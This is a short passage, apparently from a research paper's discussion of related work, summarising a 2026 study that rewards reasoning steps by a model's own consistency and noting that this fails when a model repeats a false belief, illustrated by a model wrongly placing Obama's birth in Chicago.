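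*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that most hallucinations in reasoning are mistakes about facts that the model gets right in other contexts. Its method rewards reasoning steps according to the model's own consistency. This needs no outside evidence, but consistency is unreliable when a model repeats the same false belief. For instance, if a model firmly associates Barack Obama's birth with Chicago, its attempts may all agree on the wrong city, and the reward could reinforce the error.
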